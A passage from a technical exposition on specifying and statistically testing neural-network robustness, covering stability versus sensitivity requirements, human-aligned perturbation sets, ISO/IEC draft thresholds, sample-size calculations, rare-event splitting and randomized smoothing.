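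Conversely, a developer whose network fails a tolerance on raw scores can divide all the scores by 1,000 and pass, without changing any labels. *LiST* (2026) uses this link between scale and sensitivity for calibration, which means matching a network's confidence to how often it is right. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" T also divides the Lipschitz constant by T, so either quantity can be used to rescale a network. Rescaling does change the confidences: multiplying scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 by 1,000 raises the top class's confidence from 66% to practically 100%.

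A small Lipschitz constant does not make the label stable either. For a one-dimensional input x, the gap 0.001 · (x − 5) has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.001. At x = 8 the label is stable for any perturbation smaller than 3. At x = 5.001 the gap is only one millionth, and a shift of just over 0.001 flips the label.

A small Lipschitz constant barely restricts which classifiers are possible. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that any two-class classifier can have a score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, provided each class is a closed set. One such function is half the difference between the input's distances to the two classes. It is positive on one class and negative on the other, and it never changes by more than the input moves, however jagged the boundary. A limit on L therefore means little without the gap, so a specification for a classifier should set a minimum for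 the ratio gⱼ(x)/Lⱼ, which rescaling does not change.

### Noise and information

A classifier should keep its label under a perturbation only if the true label also stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a perturbation a nuisance if an oracle (a human judge or any other source of the true label) gives the same label before and after it, and semantic if the oracle's label changes. The stroke that turns a 1 into a 7, for example, is semantic. A classifier can fail by changing its label under a nuisance perturbation or by keeping its label under a semantic one. A stability test can detect only the first error.

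To look for the opposite failure, they built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into a list of numbers as long as the image itself. Some of these numbers are class scores, and the rest are unused. They combined the scores from one photograph with the unused numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first, for all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network was about as accurate as ResNet-18, a common design, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. For the larger ResNet-152, a gradient search also found images that looked like one photograph but had approximately the scores of another.

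Nobody had trained these networks for robustness, so the excess invariance had another cause. Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using everything in the image that bears on it. They tested this on handwritten digits with one added pixel, whose position revealed the class. A standard network made no errors in training, but when they removed the pixel, it misclassified 73.8% of the test images, although the digits were intact. Changing the objective to discourage class information in the unused numbers reduced the reversible network's error from 57.1% to 34.7%.

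Their image swaps had no size limit, which weakens the case against stability requirements, because nobody demands the same label for two entirely different photographs. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) considered small perturbations in a follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. They point out that for a linear network, the largest singular value of its matrix (the most it can stretch any input change) limits the sensitivity, whereas the smallest singular value and the directions that the matrix maps to zero determine which changes have little or no effect. These two properties are independent. A Lipschitz limit is only an upper limit on sensitivity, so a network can satisfy it and still not respond at all to an important change.

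One of their examples uses points in 500 dimensions that lie on one of two spheres, with radius 1 or 1.3. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but leaves out ten coordinates, and it is nearly 100% accurate on test data. Moving a point along the inner sphere never changes the classifier's answer, because leaving out coordinates can't make a distance look larger, so the classifier passes a stability test there. But suppose an inner point has zero in all ten omitted coordinates. Adding about 0.83 to one of them moves the point to the outer sphere, since 1² + 0.83² ≈ 1.3², and the classifier still assigns it to the inner one.

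A second example shows how excess invariance can improve a robustness score. Suppose a digit classifier first turns every pixel below 0.5 black and every other pixel white. This thresholding removes most small changes in brightness, so the classifier does well under ℓ∞ noise. The thresholding also removes faint grey strokes that a person would see as turning a 1 into a 4.

### What a distance ball can contain

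Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turn this into a general argument. Let ε* be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different true label. Distance and oracle are misaligned at x if some input with the same true label as x lies further away than ε*. The tester has to choose a radius ε for the stability requirement:

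- If ε is no larger than ε*, the requirement does not cover the more distant input with the same label, so a network can pass and still get that input wrong.
- If ε is larger than ε*, the ball contains an input with a different true label. A network that is correct at x and stable over the ball must get that input wrong.

One of their ImageNet examples shows the misalignment. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes the photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19, but random noise of the same size is invisible. Any ℓ2 ball around the original photograph that includes the noisy version therefore also includes the pineapple version.

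A fully aligned distance would solve the problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the classification task. With such a distance, a program would need only one labelled example of each class to label any new input correctly, by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned distance, which is 0 for two inputs of the same class and 1 otherwise.

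They tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, because it was the only image task on which networks were stable over large balls. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations, shifts and resizing, and then moved the original towards that digit as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and original digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

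With an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3, this happened for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. When the program could instead change a small number of pixels by any amount, it succeeded for 55% of the digits, with a median of 25 of the 784 pixels changed. All the evaluators gave the same label for 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

The next table shows how often each network gave the new human label, counting only images that people had relabelled. The adversarially trained network learned from worst-case perturbations of up to 0.3. Binary-ABS is a robust model that works on black-and-white versions of the digits.

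| Alteration by the program | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | Binary-ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.3 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| ℓ∞ limit of 0.4 | 51% | 16% | 8% |
| Few pixels, any amount | 80% | 56% | 47% |

The ordinary network agreed with people more often in every row. Its agreement rates were modest, and because they come from parts of a set of 100 images, the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

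One network came with a proof that, for 87% of the test digits, it gives the correct original label under every change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched them 12% of the time. A network that never changes its label would match the human labels almost exactly as often, since people switched labels on 37% and 88% of the images. The match rates therefore reflect what the ball contains more than any peculiarity of this network. The proof was correct, but a constant label was the wrong requirement because people label some images in the ball differently from the original.

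A limit of 0.4 is very large. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it allows black to become 0.4 and white to become 0.6. A limit of 0.5 would allow every digit to become the same uniform grey. But the experiment gives evidence that the problem also occurs with smaller limits. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on worst-case noise of increasing size, and agreement with people on the altered digits fell as the training noise grew. Even networks trained on noise below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

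### Is the perturbation set at fault?

In principle, requiring stability causes no errors if the tester leaves semantic changes out of the perturbation set. If every perturbation in the set preserves the true label, a stable network that is correct at x is correct on the whole set. The deep learning theory textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the norm ball as a model of an attacker, not as a full account of what looks similar.

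The set is hard to build. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that shrinking the ball is not enough. They altered a photograph of a rose hip with noise, blur and stronger colour, each time up to an ℓ∞ distance of 240/255, and it still showed a rose hip. A change of the same size towards another class produced a different object, so a ball small enough to exclude that change also excludes the harmless ones.

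They propose measuring a perturbation by how far it goes towards another class. Let u be a direction of length 1 in which the true label eventually changes, and let b(u) be the distance to that change. The threat of a perturbation v is the largest value, over all such directions, of

max(⟨v, u⟩, 0) / b(u)

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the length of v along u. If the boundary is 10 units away, a perturbation of length 10 straight towards it has a threat of at least 1. Random noise of length 10 in 10,000 dimensions typically has a component of only about 0.1 along any one direction, which contributes about 0.01. The true boundary is unknown, so in practice Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the directions from training images with other labels. Distances learned by neural networks are another option, but they note that attackers can fool those as well.

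Other replacements also need a stand-in for the oracle. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) describes training that alternates between label-preserving and label-changing perturbations and uses the network's own prediction as a proxy for the true label. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the ball with a model of natural variation and trains the network on the worst cases from that model. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) state that a perturbation is meaningless only relative to some observer, usually a person, and show that a second network can be that observer.

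No method can avoid this completely, because any image equals a labelled example plus some perturbation. A tester who could identify every label-preserving perturbation of one example from each class could therefore classify every image. But a useful test does not need to include every harmless perturbation. If engineers have measured a camera's sensor noise and know that it never hides a sign, stability under that noise is a sound requirement, even though it leaves other failures untested. The reply therefore works for a limited set of perturbations backed by evidence, but not for a ball chosen for convenience.

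The ℓ∞ balls usually used for colour photographs have radii of 4/255 or 8/255, much smaller than those in the MNIST study. Researchers disagree about whether even these are free of information. In trials described in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people could tell that an image had been altered more than 80% of the time at 8/255, though noticing an alteration is different from seeing another object. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that successful attacks at 8/255 "not infrequently" changed what people saw, but this is a preliminary observation with no measured rate.

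Medical images give a stronger reason for caution about requiring stability. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that networks which learned only from features that a change of 4/255 can overturn still classified new images well above chance. Networks trained to be stable under changes of that size lost accuracy on unaltered images. Requiring stability therefore meant treating some evidence about the diagnosis as noise. A hospital might still prefer a network that doesn't use such fragile evidence, but it should know that this can reduce accuracy.

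Another possible defence of small balls, that they teach a network to divide images into classes as people do, has little support from a test of four ImageNet networks trained for stability at 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each network matched individual people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, whereas the majority choice of other participants matched them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

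On every image the two networks gave opposite answers, so exactly one of them could match a given person, and the average agreement over the four networks had to be about 50%. The figures near 50% are therefore weak evidence that the networks judge differently from people, though they do show that none of the four was clearly closer to human judgement than the others. A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

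There is also evidence that training for stability improves a network's invariances. Nanda and colleagues generated images that one network could barely distinguish from an original, then measured how similar a second network's responses to the two were, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Two ordinary networks with different random starting weights scored about 0.6, and two adversarially trained ones about 0.94. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) similarly finds that the invariances of robust networks were easier for other networks to interpret than those of a standard one. Both comparisons, however, tested the invariances on other networks rather than on people. And when Nanda and colleagues searched for images on which the second network would differ most, the score fell below 0.1 for both kinds of training. Robust networks can share most of their invariances and still respond very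 differently to images chosen to separate them, as in the experiment by Reznik and colleagues. According to *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), it is still an open question whether stability under small changes also protects against large changes that should alter the network's label but don't.

### Choosing a requirement for the task

ISO/IEC advises using stability for classification and sensitivity for regression, a choice based on the type of output. The tester also has to check whether each perturbation changes the correct output. If the correct output stays the same, a classifier should be stable and a regression network's output should stay within a tolerance. If the correct output changes, neither requirement is suitable, and the tester should compare the network's new output with the new correct answer.

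Sensor noise, mild blur and small changes in brightness don't change the correct label of a speed-limit sign, so a tester can require a sign classifier to be stable under all three. The tester should not require stability under a painted stroke that turns 30 into 80, because the correct label changes. If another part of the car also uses the classifier's confidence, for instance to decide whether to warn the driver, the confidence needs its own tolerance, because it can change a lot while the label stays the same.

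Now take a network that predicts a car's braking distance. For a car with locked wheels on a level road, the physical value is roughly

D = s² / (2μg)

where s is the speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. At 20 metres per second with μ = 0.7, D is about 29 metres. One extra metre per second adds about 3 metres. Stability under changes of speed would force the network to be wrong, and so would a Lipschitz limit of 1 metre for each metre per second. The limit has to be at least as large as the steepest slope of the true quantity in the domain, and at 40 metres per second that slope has doubled to nearly 6. Friction matters even more, since halving μ on a wet road doubles the distance to 58 metres.

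If the network estimates speed and friction from camera images, pixel noise changes neither of them, and a fixed tolerance is appropriate. The engineers can derive it from the safety distance that the car keeps. If they can spare half a metre for this source of error, the tolerance is 0.5 metres. For changes in speed or friction, the requirement becomes

|f(T(x)) − D(T(x))| ≤ δ

where D(T(x)) is the true braking distance after the change. A network that always predicts 29 metres passes the noise test with no displacement at all. On the wet road it fails this one by 29 metres.

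## Testing stability from samples

A single flip among the sampled perturbations disproves the claim that a network's label never changes, but samples without a flip can't prove it, because an untried perturbation may still flip the label. If the perturbation set is continuous, the flips may even lie in a region of zero probability, such as a single point, which random draws would practically never hit. A tester who works from samples therefore needs a weaker claim, such as that the violation probability p is below a stated limit θ. The claim also has to name the distribution of the perturbations, because Gaussian and uniform noise of the same average size can give the same network different values of p.

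The null hypothesis has to be that the network is unstable, meaning p ≥ θ. If a tester instead assumes stability and rejects it only after seeing a flip, a network that flips on 5% of perturbations will pass 60% of the time with ten draws and 77% of the time with five. Testing less therefore makes an unstable network more likely to pass. A finding of "no significant change" has the same weakness, since a small sample can produce it for almost any network. If the tester assumes instability, a smaller sample makes it harder for a network to pass, and below a certain sample size a network cannot pass even if no flips are observed.

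### How many perturbations are enough

If every draw is independent, a network with violation probability p survives n perturbations without a flip with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

To show at 95% confidence that the failure probability p is below θ, the tester needs n large enough that a network with p = θ would pass all n tests at most 5% of the time, so (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ 0.05. For θ = 1%, the smallest such n is 299, since 0.99²⁹⁸ is just above 0.05 and 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below it. For small θ, the required n is close to 3/θ.

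| Limit θ on the violation probability | Draws without a flip, 95% confidence | Draws without a flip, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| One in a million | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% takes only about 50% more draws, but making the limit ten times lower takes ten times as many.

The limit on the violation probability should depend on how the network is used. A camera that takes 30 frames a second, each with fresh noise, produces a million frames in a little over nine hours. At a violation probability of one in a million, a flip would occur about every nine hours in a single car and about every 33 seconds across a fleet of 1,000 cars. Whether that matters depends on how a car responds to one wrong output.

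A test that allows no flips can also fail a good network. If the true violation probability is 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, the network still fails 26% of the time on 299 draws. The tester can allow some flips by drawing a larger sample. Allowing one flip requires 473 draws, and allowing three requires 773. The same network passes the three-flip test about 99% of the time.

The tester has to choose the sample size and the number of permitted flips before starting. A network with p = 1% passes a test that permits no flips in 299 draws about 5% of the time. If a developer may repeat the test with new noise until the network passes, the chance of passing within 20 attempts is about 64%.

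### Many perturbations of few images

A tester with 100 photographs and 1,000 perturbations of each has 100,000 outputs. If none of them flips, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003% on the average violation probability over those 100 photographs. The bound for any one photograph is 0.3%, because each had only 1,000 perturbations.

If a test applies 1,000 random perturbations to each of 100 random photographs and finds no violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation probability for photographs in general is about 3%. Treating the 100,000 outputs as independent would give a bound of 0.003%, which is too low. Suppose 3% of all photographs flip under every perturbation and the other 97% never flip. The violation probability is then 3%, but a sample of 100 photographs contains none of the unstable ones 4.8% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰), and the test then finds no violations. Testing more perturbations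 of the same photographs would not lower the 3% bound.

Real networks usually lie somewhere between this case and full independence. For the precision of an estimated flip rate, survey statisticians use an effective sample size. With k images and m perturbations of each, it is

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two outcomes on the same image. With k = 100 and m = 1,000, a correlation of 0.5 leaves an effective sample of only 200, and even a correlation of 0.01 reduces 100,000 to about 9,100.

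There is some evidence that ρ can be high. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) compares two networks trained on CIFAR-10 images, one with random noise and one with worst-case perturbations. Under noise, the network trained on worst-case perturbations got the vast majority of images either almost always right or almost always wrong, while the noise-trained network had many images in between. Part of this difference comes from images that the first network misclassified even without noise, because errors were counted against the true label. The results still suggest that repeatedly perturbing one image adds the least information for the networks that developers have worked hardest to make stable.

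For a claim about photographs in general, the best use of 100,000 network calls is to test one perturbation of each of 100,000 photographs. Estimating how many photographs are unstable requires several perturbations of each. For example, a tester could define a photograph as unstable if its violation probability is 1% or more, then test 299 perturbations of each of 299 photographs, using about 89,000 calls. An unstable photograph would show at least one flip at least 95% of the time. If no photograph shows a flip, the tester can conclude at 95% confidence that fewer than about 1.05% of photographs are unstable. The photographs also have to be independent of one another, so consecutive frames from one video would not be suitable.

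### Accuracy drop and failure rate

In its draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC describes two basic procedures. The performance-drop procedure measures accuracy under normal conditions and again under perturbation, and subtracts. The direct procedure applies a perturbation to each test input, checks whether the output responds as required, and reports the percentage of failures. They can give opposite verdicts on the same outputs. Consider 1,000 images before and after added noise:

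| | Correct under noise | Wrong under noise |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before noise** | 820 | 80 |
| **Wrong before noise** | 80 | 20 |

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images with 90% accuracy both before and after a perturbation, so the drop in accuracy is zero. Its predictions can still have changed. If 80 images went from correct to wrong, 80 went from wrong to correct, and 10 of the 20 that were wrong both times moved from one wrong label to another, then the predicted label changed on 170 images. The failure rate for stability is 17%.

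The accuracy drop can never exceed the flip rate, because an image can go from correct to wrong only if the network's prediction flips. A network with a flip rate below 2% therefore has an accuracy drop below 2 percentage points. But a network with a small accuracy drop can still have a high flip rate, so the tester should count flips when checking a stability requirement.

The measured drop in accuracy is zero, but the true drop is uncertain. The standard error of the difference is √(80 + 80)/1,000, or about 1.3 percentage points, so the 95% upper bound on the true drop is just above 2 points. If the requirement was a drop below 2 points, the test narrowly fails to establish that the network meets it.

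The image benchmark in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) includes a more elaborate drop measure. It subtracts a network's error on clean images from its error at each of five severities of a corruption, adds up the differences, and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network that acts as a yardstick:

relative error = Σₛ (Eₛ − E_clean) / Σₛ (Eₛ − E_clean)_AlexNet

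If a network's five differences add up to 110 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 165, the network's relative error is 110/165, or 0.67. A network that gives every image the same label scores 0, the best possible score unless a network improves under noise. That same network does badly on another of the benchmark's measures, which leaves out the subtraction.

Accuracy drop can be measured without pairs of original and perturbed inputs. If a tester has one set of photographs taken by day and another taken at night, the night images have no originals, so the tester cannot count flips. ISO/IEC considers accuracy drop especially useful for conditions outside the intended domain, and the direct procedure especially useful for stability and sensitivity inside it. The direct procedure compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with true labels, so testers don't have to annotate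 the data first.

### What the draft's thresholds leave open

For both procedures, ISO/IEC requires a threshold to be set before the assessment, based on the task, the use case and good practice. The system counts as robust if the measured drop or failure rate is below that threshold. This only partly prevents a developer from moving the threshold after a bad result. A developer who sets none at the start of a project may set one during development, in light of a baseline evaluation of performance, so the threshold may reflect what the network can already do.

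The clauses on thresholds do not specify a sample size or a confidence level, and they compare the threshold with the measured rate rather than with an upper bound on the true rate. For example, if the limit is 1% and none of 50 test perturbations flips the prediction, the network passes with a measured rate of 0%, although the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 5.8%. A network whose prediction flips under 2% of perturbations would pass this test 36% of the time. A sound specification would also state the perturbation distribution, the number of images, the number of perturbations per image and the confidence level, and would require the upper bound to be below the threshold.

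ISO/IEC also requires each part of the domain to be evaluated against its own threshold. Requiring a pass in every part doesn't raise the risk of approving a network with a bad part, since that part still has to pass its own test. But it does make good networks more likely to fail. If there are 20 parts, each with a 1% limit and a test that allows no flips in 299 draws, a network whose true flip rate is 0.1% everywhere passes all 20 tests only about 0.25% of the time. Drawing a larger sample in each part and allowing a few flips solves this problem.

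Industrial practice has a similar gap. *On Assessing ML Model Robustness* (Awadid and Robert) describes the process of Confiance.ai, a French research programme on AI for safety-critical systems. The engineer sets a maximum tolerable deviation at a given intensity of perturbation, perturbs the test set, and compares the network's behaviour on the perturbed and unperturbed sets. If the deviation is slightly too large, the engineer may reduce the intensity until the network meets the limit. Reducing the intensity is a reasonable way to learn how much perturbation a network can tolerate, but it cannot show that the network met the original requirement, and every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) lists standardized certification processes and benchmarks among the field's open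 needs.

The draft has another type of threshold, a critical probability that the violation probability must stay below. ISO/IEC places this under statistical reliability engineering, named after the methods engineers use to estimate how often a structure will fail. It also lists Shannon entropy and Monte Carlo dropout there, though neither estimates a violation probability. Shannon entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the classes. A network can have low entropy at every tested input, with 99% confidence each time, even if its predicted class changes from one input to another. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off parts of the network and records how much the output varies. It tests a different kind of stability because it perturbs the network rather than the input.

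### Stopping early

Plain sampling with a fixed number of draws wastes effort on clear cases. If a network flips under 30% of perturbations and the limit is 10%, a few dozen draws already make the failure obvious. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, describe a program called PROVERO that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The user chooses a limit θ, a margin η and an error rate α, and gets this guarantee:

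- If p ≤ θ, the program answers "yes" with probability at least 1 − α.
- If p > θ + η, it answers "no" with probability at least 1 − α.

The test does not guarantee a correct answer when p is between θ and θ + η, so a "yes" supports only the claim that p is at most θ + η. In some tests on handwritten digits, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" meant p ≤ 0.0011, which is eleven times θ.

The program begins with tests that need few samples. In one example, the true value of p is 0.3, with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and α = 0.01. The program first checks whether p is well below the limit θ, by testing whether it is under 0.03 or over 0.06. When that fails, it tests whether p is under 0.15 or over 0.25. The sampled rate is close to 0.3, so it can answer "no". This takes 4,246 samples, whereas a method that estimates p to within η, whatever its value, needs more than 55 million. The program has to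 narrow its intervals to the width η, which takes the most samples, only when p is close to θ.

Looking at the data repeatedly normally raises the error rate, as it does for the developer who retries a failed test. To prevent this, Baluta and colleagues calculate in advance the largest number of intervals the program could test and divide α equally among them, so the chance that any of the tests gives a wrong result is at most α.

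PROVERO gave a definite answer in more than 95% of the digit cases and 98% of the ImageNet cases in a test on 38 networks, five of them large ImageNet classifiers. It needed 27 to 687 times fewer draws than the estimation method, but still averaged about 658,000 draws per image for VGG16, an image classifier, with θ = η = 0.001. Showing only that p is below 0.002 at 99% confidence takes 2,301 draws, if none of them flips. However, a network with p = 0.001 would pass this simpler test only 10% of the time, whereas PROVERO guarantees that it passes 99% of the time. Much of the difference in draws comes from PROVERO's need to pass networks near the limit reliably.

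Even with early stopping, a program that draws perturbations independently still needs a number of draws proportional to 1/θ when θ is very small, because it has to keep drawing until a rare event occurs.

### Reaching rare failures

Multilevel splitting speeds up the search by using more than the label. Physicists developed it in the 1950s for particles that rarely get through a barrier, and Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. For each perturbed input they compute how far the best rival class is ahead of the original one:

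s(x) = max over i ≠ c of (fᵢ(x) − f_c(x))

This is negative while the original class c leads, and a value of 0 or more counts as a violation. It shows which perturbations have come close to a flip. The procedure is:

1. Draw N random perturbations and sort them by s.
2. Keep the top tenth. The lowest value of s among them becomes the first level.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
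4. Move each copy many times by small random steps, rejecting any step that takes it below the level, so that the copies spread out over the region above it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches 0.

Each round reaches a region about a tenth as probable as the last, and multiplying these fractions gives the violation probability p. If p is 10⁻¹², twelve rounds are enough. With 10,000 perturbations per round and 1,000 steps for each, the twelve rounds take about 10⁸ calls to the network. Plain sampling would need about 3 × 10¹² draws just to bound a probability that small.

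Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. A solver had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and that the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property missed 8. Neither method reported a violation of the other 328. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for plain sampling. This is good evidence that splitting works on a small network. On a larger network, with about two million weights, its estimates agreed with those from plain sampling wherever plain sampling could produce one, but its estimates for the rarest failures could not be checked this way.

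Any violation that the procedure finds is a genuine counterexample, but it may find none even when some exist. If p is exactly zero, the levels approach 0 without reaching it, so Webb and colleagues stop the program once its running estimate falls below a cutoff and report zero, without an error rate. The method also relies on s to guide the samples towards violations. If a network flips only when one exact pattern of pixels appears, and nothing similar to that pattern reduces the margin, keeping the survivors of each round does not bring the samples closer to it.

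*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a hypothesis test whose null hypothesis is p > θ. The algorithm keeps N perturbations, often only two. At each step it discards the one furthest from flipping the label, copies one of the others, and moves the copy at random, rejecting any move that would leave it further from a flip than the discarded one was. The network is certified unless all N perturbations flip the label before the algorithm reaches its maximum of m steps.

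The choice of m comes from a known result. If each new perturbation is an independent draw from the region above the current level, the number of steps before the program reaches a violation follows a Poisson distribution with mean N · ln(1/p). For N = 2 and p = 10⁻¹⁰ the mean is about 46, and fewer than 1% of runs last 64 steps. So with θ = 10⁻¹⁰ and α = 1%, m is 64, and the program certifies a network only if it takes 64 steps without reaching a violation. At 40 random moves per step, that takes about 2,600 calls to the network, compared with roughly 46 billion for plain sampling at the same confidence. Lowering θ to 10⁻³⁰ raises m only to 167, because the number of steps grows with ln(1/θ).

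This method's weak point is that it assumes independent draws. A copy may still resemble its source after 40 small moves, and with only two perturbations there is only one possible source. Tit and colleagues prove that the error rate approaches the stated one as the number of moves grows, but their proof doesn't give the number of moves needed for a particular network. The 299-draw test doesn't have this problem, because independent draws of noise are easy to produce.

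Their largest test used 100 ImageNet photographs that each network had classified correctly. At θ = 10⁻¹⁵ and uniform noise of up to 0.02 in ℓ∞ distance, the program certified 81% of the photographs for ResNet50, using 1,537 calls on average. On handwritten digits with noise of up to 0.1, it certified 85%, while DeepPoly, a program that tries to prove stability, succeeded for 22%. DeepPoly often fails to prove that stable digits are stable, and sampling often misses unstable ones, so the share of digits that are stable under every such perturbation probably lies between the two figures.

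A follow-up paper, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), uses the network's gradients to steer the random moves. Gradients show which small changes to the input raise s fastest. On a linear test function with a known violation probability of 10⁻¹², the versions with gradients were much more accurate for the same number of calls, even with each gradient counted as two calls. At 10⁻⁶, the advantage disappeared when the number of calls was large. The method needs access to the network's internals, which a customer or an outside auditor may not have. Tit and colleagues also note that rare-event simulations are known to tend to underestimate the probability. A typical run gives an estimate that is too low and an occasional run gives one that is far too high, so a single low estimate can mislead. Other methods estimate the same quantity,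 including *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021). The December 2025 ISO/IEC draft gives the 2018 and 2021 methods as its examples of how to estimate a violation probability.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns a violation probability into a worst-case guarantee by changing the classifier. Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy, and returns the label that f gives most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter gave the standard formula for its stable radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If f returns the label c for at least a share q of the noisy copies, with q above one half, then g returns c for every input within an ℓ2 distance of

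R = σ · Φ⁻¹(q)

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is the value below which a share q of a standard normal distribution lies. For q = 0.99 this value is 2.33, so σ = 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16.

The formula holds whatever f is, because it assumes the worst case. Suppose an attacker shifts the input by v. Of all base classifiers that return c for a share q of the noisy copies around x, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to v. (This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result on hypothesis tests.) For that classifier, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(q) away from x. After the shift, the share of copies with label c is

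Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖v‖₂/σ)

which stays above one half as long as ‖v‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(q). Every other base classifier does at least as well.

The tester doesn't know q exactly, so they use a lower confidence bound instead. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the label c, q is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, and σ = 0.5 gives a radius R of 1.37. If all of 100,000 copies get the label c, the radius rises only to 2.01. For a given q, R grows in proportion to σ, but a larger σ also makes the copies harder to classify, which lowers q.

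The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still flip to another label under a tiny perturbation of x, provided that such flips are rare among the noisy copies. A company that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time therefore has no guarantee. Baluta and colleagues use a diagram of two base classifiers to show why f and g can differ. The first classifier's nearest flip is further from x, but it mislabels most of the surrounding ball, while the second has a closer flip but labels most of the ball correctly. The second is better after smoothing, so a developer who plans to smooth a network should compare violation probabilities under the noise rather than distances to the nearest flip.

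### Rare failures and worst-case failures

In the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC claims that statistical methods can explore the entire input space, which fits badly with the introduction's description of that space as "hard to explore exhaustively". Sampling is useful because it does not need to cover the whole space. An image with ten pixels requires the same 299 draws as one with ten million, because the claim being tested is about a probability rather than every possible input.

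Almost all uniform draws from a high-dimensional ball land near its surface. In an ℓ2 ball of radius ε with 10,000 dimensions, the chance that a draw has a length below 0.99ε is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴⁴. A tester who samples this way therefore tests only perturbations of almost the full size, and would miss a network whose prediction changes under small perturbations but not under large ones.

A network can fail under a worst-case perturbation even if random perturbations almost never make it fail. The linear score gap used earlier to compare Lipschitz constants is an example. It has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.01 on each of 10,000 pixels, so lowering every pixel by 0.04 reduces the gap by 4 and flips the label. If the change to each pixel is instead drawn independently and uniformly between −0.04 and 0.04, the changes mostly cancel out, and the gap moves by a standard deviation of only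 0.023. Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a flip below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Three million draws will not find the flip, and a perfectly accurate splitting test will correctly certify the network at θ = 10⁻⁵⁰, even though an attacker who knows the weights can find the flip immediately.

Tit and colleagues found this gap in their 2021 experiments on 45 collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft. They set θ at 10⁻⁵⁰ and compared the sampling program's results on 225 cases with those of a complete verifier. The program certified every case that the verifier had proved. It also certified 9 of the 112 cases in which the verifier had found a violation, and ten repeated runs gave the same decisions. Tit and colleagues conclude that even 10⁻⁵⁰ was not low enough. The sampler may instead have missed failures more probable than 10⁻⁵⁰ because 40 moves per step were too few.

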